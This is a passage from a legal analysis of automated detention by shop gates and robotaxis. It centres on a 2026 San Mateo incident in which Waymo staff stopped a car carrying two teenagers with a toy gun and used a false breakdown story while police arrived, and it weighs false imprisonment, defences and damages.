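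Putting an attendant beside the gate doesn't necessarily stop the decision from being automated. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an attendant who holds everyone the software flags makes very little difference. A shopper can also claim compensation for distress, however minor, if she proves she suffered it, whereas the law of negligence would ignore such a small harm.

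The United Kingdom loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions by machine alone in most cases, if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The old restriction remains for sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. A British supermarket can therefore automate a gate that tracks trolleys more easily than one that recognises faces. The right to human intervention only helps a shopper stopped at a gate if someone comes while they are still there.

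The EU's AI Act will go further for facial recognition. It treats systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces as high-risk, and users may not act on a match until at least two trained people have separately confirmed it. Foodstuffs North Island used a similar check in its New Zealand trial. Under a deal that the European Parliament and the member states reached in May 2026, the Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A camera system that only works out who has paid, without identifying anyone, probably isn't high-risk.

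American shoppers have little comparable protection. California's new rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, but not being held at a shop door.

### Licences for guards, and for the people behind the robots

Most American states license security guards, and the licence usually includes training on when a guard may detain someone. In California, a company that supplies "a watchman, guard, patrolperson, or other person" to protect property must hold a private patrol operator licence. Its guards must register with the state and learn about powers of arrest and the use of force before they start work.

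A robot is not an "other person", so a vendor that sells a patrol robot and leaves the customer to run it probably doesn't need this licence. But a company like the one behind the Atlanta robot dogs, whose staff watch the cameras and send out the machine, is supplying people who protect property. There seems to be no reason why working from a desk should matter. Those staff make the same decisions as a guard at the door with less information, so they need the training at least as much.

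English law deals with remote staff more directly. The Private Security Industry Act 2001 requires a licence for people who guard premises for a client, and for contractors who watch the public through CCTV for that purpose. Working without one is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. A shop's own employees generally don't need a licence to watch its cameras, so a supermarket could avoid the rule by using its own employees to run its gates.

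A missing licence doesn't usually make a detention unlawful, because the shopkeeper's privilege and citizen's arrest belong to merchants and ordinary people. Georgia is the exception because it gives licensed guards their own power to detain. An unlicensed robot company there has to rely on whatever narrower power its client has.

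## The San Mateo robotaxi stop, taken through every step

At about 2:10 p.m. on Monday 6 July 2026, a Waymo representative told San Mateo police by phone that two people were shooting out of one of its cars and seemed drunk. According to Phan (2026), in *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns*, someone at the company was watching the riders live and kept officers updated. Police spokesperson Jeanine Luna said in KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) that the worker had seen the gun recoil and had described it as black, with the riders raising and lowering it, passing it back and forth and hiding it from passers-by.

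Waymo disabled the car in a shopping centre parking lot and told the riders it was having trouble. Luna called this a "ruse" that let officers get into position. About half a dozen officers with a police dog then surrounded the car and ordered the riders out. Some had stun guns, and 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking* describes a police video in which several approach with guns drawn. The riders were 15-year-old boys. Officers found an open container of alcohol and a painted-over toy gun that fires water beads. They released the boys to their parents without arresting them.

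### Where the accounts differ

The most important conflict is over whether the doors were locked. A Los Angeles lawyer, Yahoudai (2026), titled his blog post *Waymo Locks Two Rowdy Teens in Car Until Police Arrive*, although the post quotes Luna's statement that the boys were not locked in. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Luna told NPR the boys had every right to get out before the police came but did not. The police have an interest in saying this, since people were criticising their part in the stop, but nobody has produced evidence that it is wrong.

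Reports also disagree about who stopped the car. ABC News' *Waymo calls police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (2026) says the police did, while the Associated Press reported that Waymo pulled the car over and notified officers. Conway (2026), in *Some People are Trying to Make a Controversy Out of Waymo Reporting*, writes that other drivers had also called 911, but Stumpf, in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids*, writes that the call came from Waymo and not from bystanders. It isn't clear whether a person or software first noticed the gun, and Luna said she didn't know what had alerted the company.

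The police sent the case to the district attorney, and Luna said any charges would depend on the cabin video. No charge or lawsuit had become public by early December 2026, but California keeps most juvenile cases confidential, so this is weak evidence that no charge was filed. Waymo declined to comment and sent KTVU its policy statements.

### Were the boys confined?

The boys could not safely get out while the car was moving, but they had chosen to ride in it, and Waymo's cars have a button that asks the car to pull over. They had not agreed to be driven to meet the police, so they were arguably confined from the moment the car changed course. That argument is weak unless the detour was long or the button had stopped working, and nobody has reported either.

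The company can argue that the boys were free to leave once the car had parked, because the doors were unlocked, it was mid-afternoon outside a shopping centre, and 15-year-olds know how to open a car door. The boys can reply that deceit kept them there. California's model jury instruction on false imprisonment lists fraud and deceit, alongside barriers and force, as ways of depriving someone of freedom of movement. A Waymo help page also tells riders to stay in the car with their seat belts on after it pulls over, and to contact Support. A boy who hears that the car has a problem may therefore think he is supposed to stay in his seat.

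Even so, under the same instruction the deceit has to compel the person to stay. If the voice had told the boys that the doors had jammed, or that a power line had fallen beside the car, the lie would have confined them. A story about car trouble gives people a reason to wait but leaves them free to go, and many adults would have got out and called another taxi. On the facts the police gave, a court would probably find that the boys were not confined until the officers arrived.

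The boys didn't know that anybody was holding them, which would defeat most claims under the Second Restatement. But in *Scofield v. Critical Air Medicine* (1996), where an air ambulance company had misled accident victims about its identity before flying them out of Mexico, the California Court of Appeal held that a person need not be aware of false imprisonment while it is happening. The boys would therefore not lose for lack of awareness, but they would still have to show that the lie confined them.

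### Riding against the rules

Waymo and its state regulators both require minors in California to ride with an adult, so neither boy should have been in the car without one. Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* describes parents in San Francisco and Silicon Valley who ignore the rule because they are unlikely to be caught. Breaking the rule doesn't defeat the boys' claim, since people who break a company's rules can still sue it for locking them up.

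The terms of service help the company only a little. The version Waymo (2023) published bans anything resembling a weapon, including toy guns, lets the company end a person's right to use the service at any time, and purports to bind guests. Those clauses are a good reason to stop the ride and ask the boys to get out, but they don't authorise the company to keep them waiting for the police by telling them a false story.

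Even these terms may not bind the boys, who were too young to be in the car. Under section 6710 of California's Family Code, a minor can usually cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. The terms also send most disputes to private arbitration, so cancelling them could put the claim before a judge. That might lead to the first published decision on a robotaxi detention.

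If a court found that the boys had been confined, their decision to sit and wait would not count as consent, because the company's lie had caused it.

### Whose decision was it?

Intent is easy to prove here, because someone at Waymo told the boys a false story to keep them where they were. It is harder to tell how much of this was the police's idea. Luna said that Waymo was able to "disable the vehicle for us" and that the story was used because officers needed to set up, while Stumpf writes that the police coordinated the stop with Waymo's help. If an officer asked for either the stop or the story, the government's involvement began before anyone drew a gun, and the Fourth Amendment applies from that earlier point.

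That probably would not change the result. An identifiable witness was describing gunfire from a moving car while watching it happen. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court accepted a traffic stop based on much weaker evidence, an anonymous 911 call about dangerous driving. The drawn guns don't necessarily turn the stop into an arrest. In *People v. Celis* (2004), California's Supreme Court held that officers who stopped a suspected drug trafficker at gunpoint and handcuffed him had only detained him.

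Luna called the detention "wholly appropriate" under the circumstances. When a woman complained on Facebook about the drawn guns, the department replied that officers hadn't known the riders were minors until afterwards. The police view is probably legally right, given the information the officers had.

The boys couldn't easily sue over the phone call. Section 47 of California's Civil Code protects reports to the police unless the caller knows the report is false or recklessly disregards whether it is true. Their claim would have to focus on what Waymo did with the car and what it told them.

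### Arrest, theft and safety

Citizen's arrest does not fit these facts well. Firing a gun from a car can be a felony in California, but nobody fired one, so the two felony grounds fail no matter how real the toy gun looked. The remaining ground is an offence committed in the worker's presence. The worker was watching live, and a 15-year-old with alcohol on a public street is committing a misdemeanor. But an arrester must normally announce the arrest and the reason for it, and Waymo said instead that the car had broken down. An arrester who catches a suspect in the middle of an offence may say nothing, but a court seems unlikely to extend that exception to a false explanation.

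The shopkeeper's privilege doesn't help the company because nobody suspected the boys of stealing. The broader *Collyer* privilege doesn't help either, because it covers threats to the company's own property and the beads were going into the street.

Safety is by far the company's best defence. If the worker saw what Luna described, a reasonable person would have feared that somebody was about to be shot, and the defence still applies if that fear was reasonable but mistaken. Waymo also called the police at once, and lying to someone is a milder way to detain them than locking a door. New York's highest court let the bus driver in *Sindle* argue justification over broken windows and lights, and apparent gunfire is far more serious.

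In *When Robotaxis Call the Cops*, the critic Lauren Weinstein (2026) objects that a human taxi driver would have told the boys to "knock it off" and then put them out of the cab. Waymo does have milder responses. Riders quoted in InsideEVs' *This Literally Happened To Me Last Night* say Waymo ended their trips over their conduct, and on its official teen accounts the company can bring a parent into the call.

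Waymo's response has also been milder in practice. Pearl (2026) reports in *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended* that several boys hung out of the windows of a Waymo in Santa Monica on 19 June, and that a witness told KTLA one looked eight or nine. Yahoudai writes that a witness who phoned the company was told it could stop the car, but saw it drive on for several more blocks. Waymo later suspended the riders' accounts.

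Weinstein's comparison with a taxi driver works for teenagers who are drinking or hanging out of a window, but not for a passenger who appears to be firing a pistol. Few taxi drivers would tell him off, and putting him out on El Camino Real would only have moved the danger to the pavement. A better criticism is that the worker might have recognised the toy by looking for longer, though whether that is fair depends on what the video showed.

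### Was it kidnapping?

Weinstein also reports that some observers thought the episode could technically be kidnapping, since Waymo is not a government agent and used deception to take the boys somewhere they had not asked to go. He adds that the label isn't very important.

In California the kidnapping label is probably wrong, because Waymo used neither force nor fear. The kidnapping statute also exempts people making a lawful citizen's arrest, although Waymo would have trouble qualifying. The critics would do better to allege false imprisonment by deceit, but they would then have to show that the boys were confined. The kidnapping argument is much stronger in England, where fraud can be enough, but an English court would still have to ask whether the apparent shooting gave Waymo a lawful excuse.

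### Changing one fact at a time

**The doors are locked.** The boys are now confined, so the company needs a safety defence. It probably has one for the few minutes before the police arrive, because letting a suspected gunman out into a shopping centre could endanger people. But if one of the boys holds the toy up to the camera, shows the worker the beads and asks to get out, the company loses that reason for keeping the doors locked. From then on it is holding two drunk children for the police. It might argue that they needed protecting from traffic, but that would justify holding them only until a parent or an officer could take over.

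**No human is involved.** Suppose software classifies the object as a gun, diverts the car, plays the breakdown message and alerts the police. If the doors are unlocked, the boys still have a weak claim, because a recorded lie confines them no more than one told by a person. If the doors are locked, the company can't easily deny intent, since it designed the sequence to hold people. It would also struggle to use the safety defence, which requires a reasonable belief, because no person held one. A judge who borrowed from the spring-gun cases might hold the company liable if the object was a toy but not if it was a real gun.

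This variation may happen soon. When a woman gave birth in a San Francisco Waymo in December 2025, the company's support team noticed "unusual activity", phoned her and alerted 911. Waymo declined to explain how the vehicle had detected the activity, according to Fortune (2025). In that case, at least, a person called the rider before anyone relied on the vehicle's alert.

**The police are 40 minutes away.** If the doors are unlocked, the boys will most likely get bored and leave. The worker then has to invent a better lie, lock the doors or let them go. A better lie makes confinement easier to prove, because a story that keeps two teenagers in a parked car for 40 minutes probably makes leaving seem impossible or dangerous. Locking them in for that long would be hard to defend unless the worker still had good reason to fear the gun, because the company would have had plenty of time to speak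 to them honestly, look at the object again and ask whose account they were using.

Suppose the riders are sober adults and the supposed gun is an umbrella that one of them is shaking dry through the window. However suspicious they looked, they have committed no offence that could support a citizen's arrest in California. If the doors were locked, the safety defence would depend on what the worker saw. A worker who reported recoil would need to explain why, since an umbrella doesn't recoil. English law would be more favourable to the company, because section 24A can excuse a reasonable mistake about a crime in progress. In either country, a jury would have much more sympathy for an innocent rider and would award higher damages.

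**The car drives to the police station.** The car is now taking the boys somewhere they didn't choose. They may not be confined if the pull-over button still works and they know it, but they are if the company has disabled it. The safety defence gets weaker, because driving an apparent gunman across town exposes more people to him than parking does. The citizen's arrest defence gets slightly stronger, because the arrester has a duty to deliver the prisoner promptly. A company that relied on both defences would have to explain why it was safe to keep driving.

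Arrest would be the stronger defence for detaining some other passengers. In June 2026 a burglar stole activewear from a San Francisco yoga studio and fled in a Waymo, according to ABC News. If a remote worker had recognised him and sent the car to the police, California's rule on arresting people who have actually committed a felony would probably have covered the detention.

### What a claimant could recover

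A person who proves false imprisonment can recover at least nominal damages, often a dollar or a few pounds, even without any injury. Compensatory damages pay for lost time, humiliation, distress, injury and lost earnings. Punitive damages, which English lawyers call exemplary damages, punish the defendant.

Awards for short detentions vary widely because they depend much more on what happened to the person than on how long the detention lasted. The last column of the table adjusts each award for inflation from the year of the appeal decision.

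| Case | What the person went through | Award | On appeal | Roughly, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whittaker* (1912) | Almost a month on a yacht, with trips ashore | $1,100 | Cut to $500 | $17,000 |
| *Collyer* (1936) | Twenty minutes in a store, then arrest | $1,500 | Reversed | $35,000 |
| *Coblyn* (1971) | A brief stop outside a shop, then a heart attack | $12,500 | Upheld | $100,000 |
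| *Sindle* (1973) | A bus ride towards a police station (mental anguish only) | $500 | New trial ordered | $4,000 |
| *Resendez* (1998) | Ten to fifteen minutes in a store, then arrest | $100,000 | Reversed | $200,000 |

Only one award for a short detention in the table survived on appeal, and that case involved a heart attack. If the San Mateo boys proved that Waymo had confined them for a few minutes, a few thousand dollars would be a good result for them, and a jury that had watched them drinking might award much less.

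The riders' worst moment was facing drawn guns, but it would be hard to blame the company's lie for that. Waymo's cars pull over for police sirens, so after the same phone call officers could have stopped the car themselves and made the same high-risk stop, only without the wait that the lie added.

Punitive damages are the larger threat. In California the claimant must show oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than usual, and a deliberate lie might count as fraud. A company normally pays only if an officer, director or managing agent authorised or approved the conduct, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee. A support agent who improvises a story is not a managing agent, but a written instruction from senior management to tell suspects that the car has broken down would put the company at much greater risk.

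In *Thompson v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1997), the Court of Appeal suggested that juries in England start at about £500 for the first hour of wrongful detention and about £3,000 for 24 hours, with the hourly rate falling as time passes. Retail prices are now about 2.7 times as high, and the courts raised damages of this kind by 10% in 2013, so the equivalent figures today are nearly £1,500 and nearly £9,000. The court's guidance was for claims against the police, but it is a sensible starting point for a claim against a company. Damages are highest for the first hour because it includes the shock, so ten minutes would normally justify more than a sixth of the first-hour figure.

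Courts award far less for very short or harmless detentions. In *Walker v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2014), a man recovered £5 after a constable kept him in a doorway for a few seconds before arresting him. Jalloh received £4,000 for a curfew that lasted 891 days. In the *Lumba* case (2011), the UK Supreme Court awarded £1 to an immigration detainee because the government would certainly have detained him even if it had acted lawfully. An operator could make the same argument where the police were about to make a lawful stop. Exemplary damages against English companies are rare and usually require proof that the defendant expected to profit from the wrong by more than it would have to pay.

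Yahoudai mentions California's two-year limit for personal injury claims, but the limit for false imprisonment is only one year. These limits are generally paused while the injured person is a child, so the San Mateo boys could sue for false imprisonment until they turn 19. The boys might also face claims. Yahoudai notes that parents in California can owe up to $56,400 for a child's wilful misconduct, which could cover an injury to a passer-by hit in the eye by a bead.

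### Proving it from video and logs

Waymo holds most of the evidence that would settle the questions about the San Mateo stop. The door records would show whether the locks were engaged and whether anyone tried a handle. Comparing the times of the 911 call and the command to divert with the police dispatch log would show whether the company stopped the car before or after it spoke to an officer. The footage on the worker's screen is the best evidence of whether the worker could reasonably have believed there was a real gun.

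An audio recording is less certain. Under Waymo's privacy policy, the company records video inside the car during trips, but records audio only during voice calls with Rider Support or when a rider turns the microphones on. There should be a recording of the breakdown story if it came over a call, but probably not of any earlier conversation in which the boys told each other it was only a toy.

A rider can ask for this material without suing. California's privacy law lets people request the personal information that a large company holds about them, and the company normally has 45 days to answer. A lawyer would also immediately send a written demand that the company keep the footage, because companies routinely delete old video. Waymo normally requires legal process before it gives footage to the police, according to Gizmodo. In San Mateo, it voluntarily described the live feed to officers,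 and the police then asked for the recording. Prosecutors wanted that video to decide on charges, and the boys would need it for a claim.

California courts admit machine records fairly readily. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a red-light camera case, the state's Supreme Court held that the images and the data printed on them were not hearsay, because hearsay is a statement by a person. Disputes over machine logs are therefore more likely to be about accuracy than admissibility. Notes that a remote worker typed during the stop can be hearsay, but courts will often admit them as business records.

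Those arguments deserve to be taken seriously. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft and false accounting based on its faulty Horizon accounting software, and the courts presumed that the computer was working properly. An entry that reads "doors unlocked" shows what the software registered, but a latch can fail without the software detecting it. Video of a boy opening and closing the door would be much better proof that the doors were unlocked.

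The log of the software's decision needs similar care. If it shows a 94% score for "firearm", that score matters less than the share of alerts that turn out to be right, as with a shop's exit gate, so the boys' lawyer should ask for earlier alerts and their outcomes. If the company can't produce the footage, that hurts its safety defence, which it has to prove. A California jury may also hold deliberate suppression of evidence against the party responsible.
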